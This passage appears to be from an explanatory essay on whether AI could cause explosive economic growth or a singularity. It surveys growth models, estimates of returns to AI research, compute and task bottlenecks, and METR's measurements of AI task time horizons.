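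DeLong warns that agreement between long-run population estimates does not make them correct. He mentions one estimate for 5000 BC that is about eight times as high as the others. Using it would lower average population growth between 5000 and 1000 BC to about a tenth of the rate in the table and raise growth in the preceding five thousand years about tenfold, turning the early acceleration into a slowdown.

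Early output figures add little independent evidence. Roodman's first value is population multiplied by a subsistence income. Hanson (2000) explains that DeLong estimated early incomes from population growth, using a relation that held between roughly 1850 and 1950. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* finds that growth in DeLong's data rises roughly in line with the size of the economy. For ancient times, however, this pattern largely reflects the population estimates used to construct the data.

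In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Ben Garfinkel examined the whole case for a long hyperbolic trend and found very little empirical support for it. He accepts that growth sped up in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, but he thinks a one-off transition explains this at least as well, since there is almost no evidence that the change continued an older pattern. The philosopher David Thorstad objects even to describing the record as accelerating growth. In his view, the world moved from slower modes of growth to faster ones, and growth within each mode was at most exponential.

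Garfinkel's criticism is strongest for the period before 1500, because Kremer's own figures show no steady acceleration between 5000 BC and then. Thorstad's description fits less well after 1500, when population growth rose in every period in the table for more than four centuries, a long time for a jump between modes. But this was a single episode, and it included new trade routes, fossil fuels, modern science and better medicine. A growing population may have caused much of this, but we cannot separate its effect from the others from the timing alone.

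Davidson replies that growth has risen even over the past 300 years, a period with better data. In Roodman's series, growth first passed 0.03% a year in about 5000 BCE, 0.3% in 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. Extending that pattern would bring 30% growth within decades. For the near future, Davidson gives more weight to the steady growth of the past century than to this extension. But he claims that nobody understands the earlier increases well enough to rule out another, and that 120 years of steady growth is too short a record to do so.

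Even if the record consists of separate growth modes, Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* points out that a still faster mode might follow the modern one. But the two readings support different kinds of forecast. If a feedback loop still operates, researchers can estimate its growth exponent and use it to calculate a date for the singularity. If growth came in separate modes, the one or two past jumps show that the growth rate can change a great deal, but they give almost no information about when it will change again.

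## Economic growth models in which AI replaces labour

Machines that could do any job might restart the loop between people and ideas, with machines taking the place of people, because firms can use extra output to build more machines. Growth theory gives conditions under which this would end in a singularity. Much of the disagreement among economists is about how far output would still depend on work that only people can do.

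### Machines that build machines

In the simplest growth models, capital K (machines, buildings and software) and labour L together produce output Y. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one can replace the other. At zero, more of one is useless without more of the other, as with left and right shoes. Below 1, the scarcer input limits output, however plentiful the other becomes. Economists usually put the elasticity between capital and labour below 1, so adding machines to a fixed workforce eventually stops raising output. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, explain that lasting growth has therefore needed technology that makes workers more productive. Such technology has advanced by about 2% a year in rich countries.

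Now suppose that machines become able to do every job. Output is then

Y = AK + BL

where A is the yearly output of one unit of capital and B is that of one worker. If output consists of machines, A is the number of machines that one machine can build in a year. Suppose people reinvest a share s of output and machines never wear out. Once machines produce nearly everything, the economy grows at a rate of sA. With A at 2 and s at 15%, that is 30% a year, with no new workers and no new technology. If technology also raises A by 2% a year, the growth rate rises in proportion, from 30% to 60% after 35 years.

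The initial growth rate depends on the cost of building an AI system that can do one worker's job. In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) used American figures for capital and labour to calculate the cost below which growth becomes explosive. They call growth explosive if world output in a year is more than 30% above its previous peak, so recovery from a disaster does not count. If people save 20% of output, the system must cost less than about $15,000. If they save 40%, the limit is about $40,000.

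Their estimate of the actual cost was also about $15,000, based on hardware prices at the time and a rough figure for how much computing a human brain does. That leaves no margin at a saving rate of 20%. The estimate also assumes software as efficient as the brain and excludes the cost of the robot bodies that physical jobs would need.

The fixed supply of land slows growth. If land and other natural resources keep a fixed share of income, long-run growth equals the growth rate of technology divided by that share. Trammell and Korinek put the share below 5%. At 5%, technology that improves by 1% a year makes output grow at a constant 20% a year.

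### Two kinds of explosion

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones distinguished two kinds of growth explosion. In a Type I explosion, the growth rate rises without limit, but output is finite on every date. In a Type II explosion, also called singular growth, output becomes infinite in finite time. The machine economy above has a Type I explosion if technology improves at a steady rate and no scarce resource limits the economy's growth. In *Economic growth under transformative AI*, an earlier version of their survey, Trammell and Korinek (2020) treat a Type II explosion as a path the economy might approximately follow until land, energy or something else ran short.

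For a Type II explosion, output must also speed up technology. Let A now be the level of technology in general, and let α be the weight of capital in production. With a fixed number of workers,

Y ∝ AK^α

where ∝ means "is proportional to". If machines also do the research, the idea production function becomes

(1/A) dA/dt ∝ K^λ / A^β

As before, λ allows for duplicated research and β for ideas getting harder to find. If capital keeps pace with output, K is proportional to AK^α, and therefore to A^(1/(1−α)). Putting this into the second equation gives

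(1/A) dA/dt ∝ A^(λ/(1−α) − β)

Growth leads to a singularity if λ/(1 − α) is greater than β, is exponential if the two are equal, and is slower than exponential if β is greater. Kremer's model of early population growth has the same structure, with people in place of machines.

For the American economy, Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimate λ/β at about 1/3. Each time technology doubles, research then needs eight times as many resources to keep up its percentage rate of progress. Whether the economy can supply them depends on α:

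- If α is 1/3, roughly capital's traditional share of income, a doubling of technology supports only 2.8 times as much capital. Growth slows down, even though machines do all the research.
- If α is 2/3, it supports exactly eight times as much, and growth is exponential.
- If machines do all the work and natural resources keep 5% of income, α is 0.95. A doubling of technology would then eventually support about a million times as much capital, far more than research needs, and growth is singular.

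Assuming that capital keeps pace with output gives the right condition for a singularity but overstates how quickly growth accelerates. People have to save before they can build, so capital falls behind when growth accelerates. With α at 0.95, λ at 1 and β at 3, the assumption gives output a growth exponent of 1.85. If people instead save a constant share of output, matching powers as Johansen and Sornette did gives an exponent of about 1.18 near the singular time. Once growth reached 30% a year, the singularity would then be about 19 years away instead of four.

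Automating research but not production has a much weaker effect at these economy-wide values. If population grows by 1% a year, it raises the long-run growth rate of technology from 0.33% to 0.5% a year. Trammell and Korinek still think automated research could matter a great deal, because it would lead sooner to machines that can do all other work. The returns to research also seem to be higher for AI software than for the economy as a whole.

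Some growth models include limits that adding researchers cannot remove. If experiments have to be done in sequence, extra researchers help only up to a point. The need for profit creates another limit. A company pays for an invention because it expects to earn money from it until a rival brings out something better. If inventions came ever faster, that period would shrink toward zero, and so would the incentive to invest. This limit applies to research done for profit, so a government could avoid it by funding research directly.

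### Research fields that speed each other up

The model so far has only one kind of technology. Better software gets more research out of existing chips, and better chips run more copies of the software. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models a network of research sectors in which progress in one raises the productivity of research in others, and higher output funds more research in all of them. In this model, growth becomes explosive if the technological and economic feedback together outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

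Sectors that would each slow down alone can become infinite in finite time when they improve together, as technology and capital do in Johansen and Sornette's model. In an invented example, let S be the efficiency of AI software and H the computing power that a fixed budget buys, so that machine research labour is S × H. Suppose λ is 0.8 and β is 1 in both fields. With hardware fixed, software has a growth exponent of 1 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.8, so its percentage growth rate falls. The same is true of hardware with software fixed. If AI does all the research in both fields and they improve in step, research labour is proportional to S². The exponent is then 1 + 1.6 − 1 = 1.6, which is above 1, so both become infinite on the same date.

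Partial automation adds less. If AI does only 5% of hardware research in this example, it adds 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.04 to the feedback. With the 0.8 from software, the total is 0.84, still short of the 1 needed for a singularity. If software contributed 0.97 instead, the extra 0.04 would be just enough, bringing the total to 1.01.

In a simulation that Davidson and colleagues calibrated to trends in AI progress, a singularity follows within six years once AI does all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors. The result depends heavily on how quickly software research runs into diminishing returns, because software is fully automated in this scenario and is the field where progress has been fastest.

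### When 90% of tasks are free

Aghion and his co-authors also described what could prevent explosive growth. They divided production into many tasks and assumed that doing more of one cannot easily make up for doing less of another. For example, a restaurant with unlimited free food still needs cooks and tables. If machines do most tasks in unlimited quantities, the remaining tasks still limit output.

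Suppose people do every task, all tasks count equally, and 90% of them then become free and unlimited. The gain depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, and on whether the people who did those tasks move to the remaining 10%.

| Elasticity σ | Rise in output if freed workers stay idle | Rise in output if they move |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.3-fold | 13-fold |
| 0.3 | 2.7-fold | 27-fold |
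| 0.5 | 10-fold | 100-fold |
| 0.75 | 1,000-fold | 10,000-fold |

At σ = 0.3, output rises only 2.7-fold if the freed workers stay idle, even though nine-tenths of all work now costs nothing. If they move to the remaining tasks, each of those tasks gets ten times as much labour, and output rises 27-fold. This would be a one-time increase rather than a singularity, but growth could still be explosive while it lasted, at about 39% a year if the rise were spread over ten years. Erdil and Besiroglu use this possibility as an argument for explosive growth that does not rely on research speeding up.

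Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, call the remaining tasks weak links. They use σ = 0.3 and apply the calculation to parts of the American economy. Software accounts for about 2% of output, so unlimited free software would raise output by less than 1%. Unlimited free cognitive work, which they put at a third of output, would raise it by less than a fifth. Both figures assume that nothing else changes, which is reasonable for software but, for cognitive work, means that tens of millions of people are left idle.

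The elasticity of substitution, σ, matters just as much. At σ = 0.75, free cognitive work would multiply output by 3.4. Elasticities tend to rise as people find new ways to work around a shortage, so a value that fits a single year may be too low over several decades.

Research has weak links too. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones (2026) gives the example of computers that invert matrices almost instantly while people still have to decide which matrix to invert. Benjamin Jones (2025) models the effect on different fields of research, where the gain from AI depends on the share of research tasks it does, how productive it is at them, and how much the other tasks slow the work.

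### How fast the last tasks have to go

Weak links did not prevent growth in the past, because people kept automating more of them. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines did 33% of tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. If no more tasks had been automated after 1950, at least 87% of the productivity growth since then would not have happened. Machines have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs, so the main gain comes from moving more work to machines.

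These figures are less reliable than they look because Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to estimate which tasks had been automated in each period, a measurement they call heroic. If the true rate of automation was half their estimate, the gap would shrink from at least 3.6 points to at least 0.1.

In one simulated economy, new ideas improve machines, and better machines take over more tasks in both production and research. If machines keep improving relative to people at the rate they have across private business, growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13% above its old trend. If machines everywhere improve as quickly as in the computer industry and eventually take over every task, income becomes infinite in about 2060. But this faster version starts with growth of 4.2% a year, about twice the slower version's rate.

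Long-run growth depends on whether machines ever take over the last few tasks. If people always have to do 3% of tasks, growth eventually falls to the rate at which people get better at them, which Jones and Tonetti assume is 0.5% a year. If machines take over every task by some date, growth explodes. In the private-business version, these two futures look the same for the next 75 years, so nobody can tell from present growth figures which one to expect.

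In Trammell and Korinek's version of the task model, if people build enough machines to keep up with automation, output grows at 1/(1 − σ) times the rate at which the share of tasks left to people shrinks. At σ = 0.3, the multiplier is about 1.4. Jones and Tonetti estimate that this share fell from 67% in 1950 to 19% in 2023, or about 1.7% a year, with no clear acceleration. For output to grow 30% a year, the share would have to shrink by about 21% a year, twelve times as fast, which would take it from 19% to about 2% in ten years. A singularity would require the share to shrink at an ever-increasing rate.

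In reply to the bottleneck argument, Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks do not prevent an explosion if the automation of tasks advances fast enough. Korinek and Donghyun Suh reach a related result in work that Trammell and Korinek describe. If automation runs ahead of the supply of machines, people will still be doing some tasks that machines could do. Each new machine can then free a worker from one of these tasks to do something else. While this continues, the economy grows as if machines could do everything, even though some tasks still need people.

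A bottleneck delays a growth explosion if machines eventually overcome it, and can cap growth if it is permanent. Trammell and Korinek doubt that any task could remain beyond machines' abilities for ever. People have a limited set of mental and physical abilities, and machines that matched them all could do both existing tasks and new ones. Jones and Tonetti's examples of tasks likely to need people for decades include calming a confused patient with dementia, running a kindergarten class and playing professional sport. Better robots could change that for the first two, but spectators may want to watch people play sport whatever machines can do.

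Economists and AI researchers often disagree more about timing than about the model. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes much of the gap between their forecasts to how seriously each side takes weak links. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026) puts growth in Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario at 13% by 2040 but predicts at least 30%, mainly because Bayesian Investor expects automation to come earlier.

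### Nordhaus's signs of an approaching singularity

Nordhaus proposed checking economic data for signs that machines were replacing labour across the economy, and he found little evidence of this. Trammell and Korinek report that one of them has updated the analysis to 2025 and reached the same conclusion. The table compares the signs he tested for with some recent figures for the United States and other rich countries.

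| Sign that a singularity is near | Recent evidence |
|---|---|
| Elasticity between capital and labour above 1 | About 0.4–0.5 |
| Rising economic growth | Long-run growth of about 2% a year, not rising |
| Computing equipment taking over investment | Less than 2% of American output in 2024, about $0.5 trillion out of $29 trillion |
| Capital's share of income heading toward 100% | 33% in 2000, 42% in 2023 |

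Jones and Tonetti take the elasticity from a 2025 study, and the capital shares are their own figures for American private business. Only the capital share has moved clearly in the direction of a singularity. If it kept rising at the rate between its last two values, it would reach 100% in about 2170. Trammell and Korinek think the rise is modest and could easily have other causes.

These tests would probably detect an explosion that began in production. Machines would have to build enormous numbers of other machines, and the spending on them would show up in investment and incomes for years before output approached a singularity. An explosion that began in research could give much less warning. AI might improve rapidly inside a few companies, but national statistics would show the change only once firms began using the new systems widely. The tests are therefore good evidence that no economy-wide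 take-off had begun by 2025, but weak evidence about whether an explosion had begun in AI research.

### How Erdil and Besiroglu weigh the objections

Erdil and Besiroglu examined nine arguments against explosive growth, including regulation, production bottlenecks, slow automation and the difficulty of making AI systems do what people want. They concluded that none of the arguments rules it out, and gave about even odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century.

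Regulation might prevent explosive growth, because governments could restrict how companies develop and use AI. But the restrictions would have to last and cover most of the world. Any country that relaxed them could gain a great deal, and cheaper computing would make them harder to enforce.

Their main complaint about many other objections is that the objections aren't quantified. For example, land or energy will limit output at some point, but judging how much this matters requires an estimate of where the limit is. Trammell and Korinek note that people use energy at less than 1/5,000 of the rate at which sunlight reaches the Earth's surface. If energy use grew in proportion to output, growth of 30% a year could continue for about 32 years before energy use matched all of that sunlight. Nobody could cover the whole planet with solar panels, so the practical limit would come sooner, but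 probably not before growth had become explosive.

Erdil and Besiroglu tested their argument for explosive growth against investment delays and found that growth in their model is only slightly slower if investment takes a few years to produce more machine workers. They also doubt that customers' preference for human work would hold growth back much, because they think people who raise this objection often underestimate how flexible a true substitute for human labour would be.

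Erdil and Besiroglu cite history to support their use of growth theory. The theory accounts for the long acceleration of growth and its end. It also implies that long-run growth cannot be much faster than the fastest population growth, which fits the historical record. But economists already knew much of this history when they developed the theory, and no economy has ever been able to manufacture its workforce. Erdil and Besiroglu themselves warn against high confidence in their estimate because it extends economic models far beyond the conditions in which anyone has tested them.

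Their models also assume that AI can replace people in most or all tasks, and explosive growth follows fairly easily from that assumption. The even odds are therefore largely a judgement about whether and when AI will be able to replace people that widely, which growth theory cannot settle.

### An explosion that GDP might miss

All these forecasts measure the economy by real gross domestic product (GDP). Statisticians could in principle fill some of the gaps in GDP by estimating the value of what it leaves out, such as improvements in health. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) suggests that AI could bring large health improvements.

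Philip Trammell describes a problem with measuring real consumption growth that better statistics would not solve. Statisticians calculate this growth by weighting the growth in the quantity of each good by its share of spending. A good that makes up 20% of spending and grows by 1% adds 0.2% to real consumption. The method works well if everyone has the same tastes and rich and poor people divide their spending in the same way. But people spend a smaller share of their income on food as they get richer, so the weights change as the economy grows.

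Trammell gives the example of an economy that produces only food until someone invents string quartets. Suppose that machines raise food production by 30% a year, while the number of performances, which depends on human musicians, rises by 1%. Once everyone has plenty to eat, they might spend 90% of their money on music. Measured growth would then be 0.1 × 30% + 0.9 × 1%, or 3.9% a year. If nobody had invented string quartets, growth would still be 30% a year, but people would be worse off, with more food than they could eat and no music.

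Measured growth also depends on the order in which goods become plentiful. If abundance of one good shifts spending toward another, growth in the second good counts for more when it comes after growth in the first. Two economies could therefore start and finish with the same quantities of goods but have different measured growth.

Trammell argues that GDP is a poor guide to prosperity when comparing possible futures with different technologies. He thinks self-replicating, general-purpose robots could bring an explosion in prosperity without an explosion in GDP, or the reverse. GDP can still be a good guide when comparing countries today, or the same country over a few decades.

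In the models with weak links, measured growth could stay low if people spent most of their money on things they want other people to do, even while machines multiplied and their products became almost free. GDP growth would be an accurate average of growth in what people bought, but a forecaster waiting for it to reach 30% could miss a transformation of nearly everything else.

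## Measured returns to AI research

A growth explosion could begin in AI research before it reached the wider economy, because AI research both produces better AI software and uses it. Researchers estimate the returns to research, r, to judge whether AI research could sustain an acceleration without new chips. This is the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research input.

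### How r relates to the growth exponent

In Jones's idea production function, the percentage growth rate of software efficiency is

(1/A) dA/dt = θR^λ / A^β

R is research effort and θ is a constant. As before, λ allows for duplicated work and β for ideas getting harder to find. If R grows at a steady rate, A eventually does too. The right-hand side is then constant, so R^λ and A^β must grow at the same rate. A therefore grows r = λ/β times as fast as R.

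When AI does all the research on fixed hardware, the growth exponent p is 1 + λ − β. Since λ equals rβ,

p − 1 = β(r − 1)

As long as ideas get harder to find, β is above zero and p passes 1 exactly when r does. (Some papers, including Ord's, use the letter r for the exponent itself.)

The table shows three invented cases in which software efficiency takes a year to double when AI takes over the research.

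| λ | β | r | p | Years for 3 doublings | Years for 10 doublings | Years to the singular time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 3.2 | 13.9 | None |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 1.25 | 1.1 | 2.8 | 7.5 | 14.9 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 1.25 | 1.2 | 2.6 | 5.8 | 7.7 |

Whether growth accelerates depends on r, but its speed also depends on β. The last two cases have the same r, but one reaches its singular time in about half as long as the other. The first two cases are on opposite sides of the threshold but only five months apart after three doublings, so a company watching its own progress could easily mistake one for the other.

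### Why the estimates fall on both sides of 1

The simplest way to estimate r is to divide the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research input. For example, *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom et al., 2020) reports that doubling the density of computer chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Over the four decades or so from then, density doubled about 20 times while the number of researchers doubled just over four times, which puts r at nearly 5. Even so, growth in chip density did not become explosive, because better chips could not replace the people designing the next ones.

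Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, compared this method with three more elaborate ones, using data on American productivity, computer chess and other software. For the chess program Stockfish, they tracked how much the computing needed to reach a given playing strength fell between 2013 and 2024. Progress was fairly steady except for a jump in 2020, when Stockfish's developers added a neural network. A simple ratio of growth rates treats the jump as part of a smooth trend, so Erdil and colleagues also developed methods that allow for random fluctuations and jumps.

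Better statistical methods could not overcome the limits of the data. Erdil and colleagues could not tell whether research input for chess should include only the few people working on the best programs or everyone working on game-playing software. The narrower group can grow much faster because it starts smaller, and faster input growth leads to a lower estimate of r. In many cases, they also could not reject the possibility that research input had no effect (λ = 0), because when input and efficiency both rise steadily, a plain time trend fits about as well as a model in which research input raises efficiency.

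*GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation would affect the economy, takes 1.25 as a typical value of r from this work. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, also think the evidence suggests that feedback could overcome diminishing returns once AI automates AI research. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated r for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Much of the probability was above 1, but the ranges were wide and extended below 1. They warned that their measures of input and output were very imperfect.

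Some of the uncertainty about language models comes from disagreement over basic growth rates. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects these rates from other studies. Staff at leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year, and the world's supply of AI chips grew about 3.3-fold. The table shows the values of r if total research effort doubled or tripled each year.

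| What the efficiency estimate covers | Rise in efficiency a year | r if effort doubles | r if effort triples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training, small models | 1.5-fold | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Pre-training, largest models | 2.5-fold | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| Pre-training, another study | 3-fold | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| All stages, lower estimate | 3.5-fold | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| All stages, higher estimate | 10-fold | 3.3 | 2.1 |

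Cunningham and colleagues use threefold growth for both efficiency and effort, which puts r exactly on the threshold. The highest value in the table is nine times the lowest, not counting errors within each study.

Using these values to forecast an explosion has two further problems. The values measure the computing needed to train a model, but the number of AI researchers a chip can run depends on the computing needed to use the model. The ratio of growth rates also equals r only while growth is steady. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used by AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months, so older figures may no longer describe research input well.

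### Research that also needs chips

Even if r were known to exceed 1, growth might not accelerate. The threshold of 1 assumes that a 1% rise in software efficiency raises research effort by 1%. If it raises effort by only m%, the growth rate is proportional to A^(mλ−β), and growth accelerates only if m × r is above 1.

Research effort could rise more slowly than software efficiency because AI researchers need chips for experiments as well as for running themselves. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, worked out when this would prevent an explosion on fixed hardware. The result depends on σ, here the elasticity of substitution between research labour and computing power, or compute:

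- If σ is above 1, extra AI labour can make up for the fixed supply of compute. As this labour grows, m approaches 1, so an r above 1 is enough.
- If σ is exactly 1, m equals labour's share of research costs. One estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite puts salaries at about a third of the cost of developing a model, in which case r would have to exceed 3.
- If σ is below 1, fixed compute puts a ceiling on research effort, and m falls toward zero. Growth can then explode only if ideas get easier to find, but in that case human researchers could cause an explosion without AI. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible.

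If labour is a third of costs and σ is 0.5, an unlimited number of free AI researchers would raise research effort by only 50%. At σ = 0.8, they would raise it about fivefold. This could still bring several years of fast progress, but growth would slow again as ideas got harder to find.

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their spending between researchers and compute from 2014 to 2024. If companies buy much more compute per researcher when compute gets cheaper relative to wages, compute and researchers are good substitutes. In the first version of their model, σ is 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, which means that when wages rise by 10% relative to the price of compute, compute per researcher rises by about 28%.

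The second version assumes that researchers need experiments close in size to the largest models. These experiments became more expensive as models grew, even though each calculation became cheaper. Companies still spent a growing share of their budgets on compute, which suggests that researchers could not do without it. The estimate of σ falls to −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. The model does not allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that compute and researchers are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes.

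The first version therefore leaves an explosion possible, and the second almost rules it out. Whitfill and Wu do not choose between them. Adding the size of training runs to the regression changed its result drastically, which should not have happened if the first version were right.

The second version depends more on the weakest data. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they set it at a third of training compute for every company and year, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite a different estimate, that final training runs used only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute that year. An error in the assumed ratio would affect the result only if the true ratio changed over the decade. The data include only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, which is too few to settle the matter.

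### Ways around a shortage of compute

Eth and Davidson answer the compute objection by arguing that better algorithms have reduced the compute needed for training runs and experiments in the past, so research could keep speeding up on the same chips. In the second version of Whitfill and Wu's model, these savings do not help, because better algorithms also improve the largest models, and experiments have to scale with those models.

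AI could get around the shortage by learning more from small experiments. If results from a run one-thousandth of full size reliably predicted those of the full-sized run, the same chips could test 1,000 times as many ideas. Whitfill and Wu include this factor in their model but assume that AI is no better than people at extrapolating from small runs. An AI that kept getting better at extrapolating would keep raising the limit on research effort.

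A shortage of training compute could also limit what better algorithms achieve. Hans Gundlach and colleagues' pre-training figures for small and large models suggest that past algorithmic improvements helped large training runs more than small ones. Cunningham and colleagues consider an extreme case in which capability equals training compute multiplied by the level of the algorithms, but raising that level above the level of compute adds nothing. If compute stops growing at level T, capability cannot exceed T², however good the algorithms become.

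They also suggest that companies may have developed algorithms that suit large training runs because they expected to keep buying more chips. If compute stopped growing, AI researchers could look for algorithms that make better use of small runs, as university laboratories already do.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, examined Anthropic's internal data and published a report in November 2026. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR saw no sign of a major limit in algorithms, compute or data that would stop progress over the next 12 months. But its view of these limits changed several times while it worked, and it had no confidence in the conclusion. Anthropic was also still adding compute, so the report does not show what would happen if compute stayed fixed.

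### Research that still needs people

The calculations so far assume that AI can fully replace human researchers. Whitfill says he and Wu study what happens after that point. If humans still have to do some essential tasks, those tasks can hold back research just as a shortage of compute can.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates two effects of better AI. Greater efficiency lets the same chips do more of the work that AI can already do, while greater capability reduces the share of tasks that only people can do. Efficiency alone eventually adds very little, because the tasks that only people can do limit overall research. With an elasticity of 0.3 between tasks and abundant AI labour, halving the share of these tasks raises research effort about 2.7-fold. If r is 1, each doubling of software efficiency would have to cut that share by at least 38% to sustain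 the acceleration.

Large numbers of AI researchers may also duplicate one another's work more than human researchers do. Naam, in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (2026), argues that adding agents speeds up work on many problems, but that on harder problems the gains shrink quickly and may stop. Naam acknowledges that there is little experimental data. If λ were only 0.2, doubling the number of AI researchers would raise their output by about 15%, and r would exceed 1 only if β were below 0.2. An r estimated from human research could therefore be too high for AI. Better software could also make each AI researcher faster rather than increase their number, which would avoid some of the duplication.

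### Whether the loop can sustain itself yet

Cunningham and colleagues tried to measure the feedback loop while people are still part of it. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if progress keeps speeding up without more human labour, compute or other outside inputs. They measured AI capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale.

On this index, doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points. If r is 1, those points would have to double research effort for the loop to sustain itself, so each point would have to raise it by about 15%.

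Cunningham and colleagues estimated the actual gain by comparing two of Anthropic's models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, the evidence did not clearly show that AI made engineers faster. By 2026, Anthropic's engineers reported that AI had raised their productivity fourfold. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, which gives an m of about 0.56. The loop would have to be almost twice as strong to sustain itself.

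Cunningham and colleagues call this a rough calculation and think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. It also comes from a survey about a different model, Claude Mythos Preview. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times. With those figures, the loop would have to be about four to seven times as strong, which is closer to the estimate of roughly 5–10 times in Naam's *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026).

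Other reasonable values would put the loop above the threshold. If r were 2.1, one of the higher values in the table of language-model estimates, each point would need to add only about 7%, so a 9% gain would be enough. The gain per point could also have risen recently. If the first 12 points doubled productivity and the last four doubled it again, the average would still be 9% a point, but the last four would each have added 19%. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has been rising, so they do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

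Passing the threshold might speed up progress only temporarily. If two processes each used half of the compute in training and AI could improve only one of them, overall efficiency would at most double, even if that process eventually needed no compute. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, expect AI agents to do best where they can test ideas with little compute, such as in writing prompts. They expect less progress in pre-training, where finding out whether a change works at full scale takes a lot of compute.

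In a METR experiment, AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. They found improvements cheaply at first, but made little further progress after spending a few thousand dollars per run. Returns to spending on human researchers fell much more slowly, with each 1% increase in speed costing an estimated $2,500. The experiment covers one narrow task, and the agents' results come from a single run.

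The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas also doubt an explosion is likely. They find that each unit of AI progress has required more research spending than the last, and estimate that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. This makes an explosion less likely but does not rule it out. Even with r at 2, each doubling of software efficiency takes about 41% more research effort than the one before, and an explosion is possible if AI increases research effort faster than that.

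### Evidence that would narrow the range

AI companies already have much of the missing data. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish the compute used to train models since 2024, which would narrow the estimates of efficiency growth. They also ask companies to report how much they spend on researchers, experiments and running AI for research, and how fast each is growing. Outsiders could then calculate the growth of research effort instead of assuming it doubles or triples each year. Measuring efficiency gains separately for small and large training runs would show how much further algorithms could improve on fixed compute.

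Estimating σ requires evidence about how research progress changes when labour and compute vary separately. A company could give research teams randomly chosen amounts of each and compare their progress, but this would be expensive. Using AI labour in place of human labour would make the experiment cheaper.

Cunningham and colleagues' cheapest suggestion is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Suppose that doubling either alone would make progress 1.4 times as fast. If doubling both would make it about twice as fast, the gains multiply and σ is close to 1. A much larger joint gain would mean that the two depend on each other and σ is below 1, while a smaller one would mean that they can replace each other. Managers' guesses would be weaker evidence than an experiment, but they would not depend on whether researchers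 measure compute in calculations or in large experiments, which gave Whitfill and Wu opposite answers.

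## The observed pace of AI progress

If AI has begun to speed up AI research, AI models should be improving faster than before. Public measurements show that progress sped up in about 2024 and has continued at a roughly steady rate since. Data from inside Anthropic, which METR examined for its report of November 2026, suggest that the pace of the company's own progress has since doubled. Neither record is long or precise enough to distinguish a single change of pace from growth that keeps accelerating.

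### How long a task AI can complete

METR's time horizon puts weak and strong models on one scale. GPT-2, from 2019, could barely produce a coherent paragraph, and no single benchmark is both easy enough for GPT-2 and hard enough for recent models. METR therefore combined three sets of tasks, as Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains. The easiest set contains 66 short steps that take software developers 1 to 30 seconds. The hardest, RE-Bench, contains research problems on which most experts make progress in eight hours. The third, HCAST, covers much of the range in between. METR timed human experts on the tasks and assumed that tasks that take people longer are harder.

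For each model, METR then fits a curve showing how the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. A model with a 12-hour horizon completes about half of the tasks that take an expert 12 hours, though it may need much less time itself. It is reliable only on far shorter tasks. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, has a 50% horizon of about 12 hours but an 80% horizon of about one hour.

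The horizons in the table are rounded figures from the newsletter Understanding AI. The last column gives the horizon's doubling time between each model and the one above it.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | Months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | March 2022 | 30 seconds | – |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | 4.0 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | 6.3 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours | 3.7 |
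| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 3.0 |

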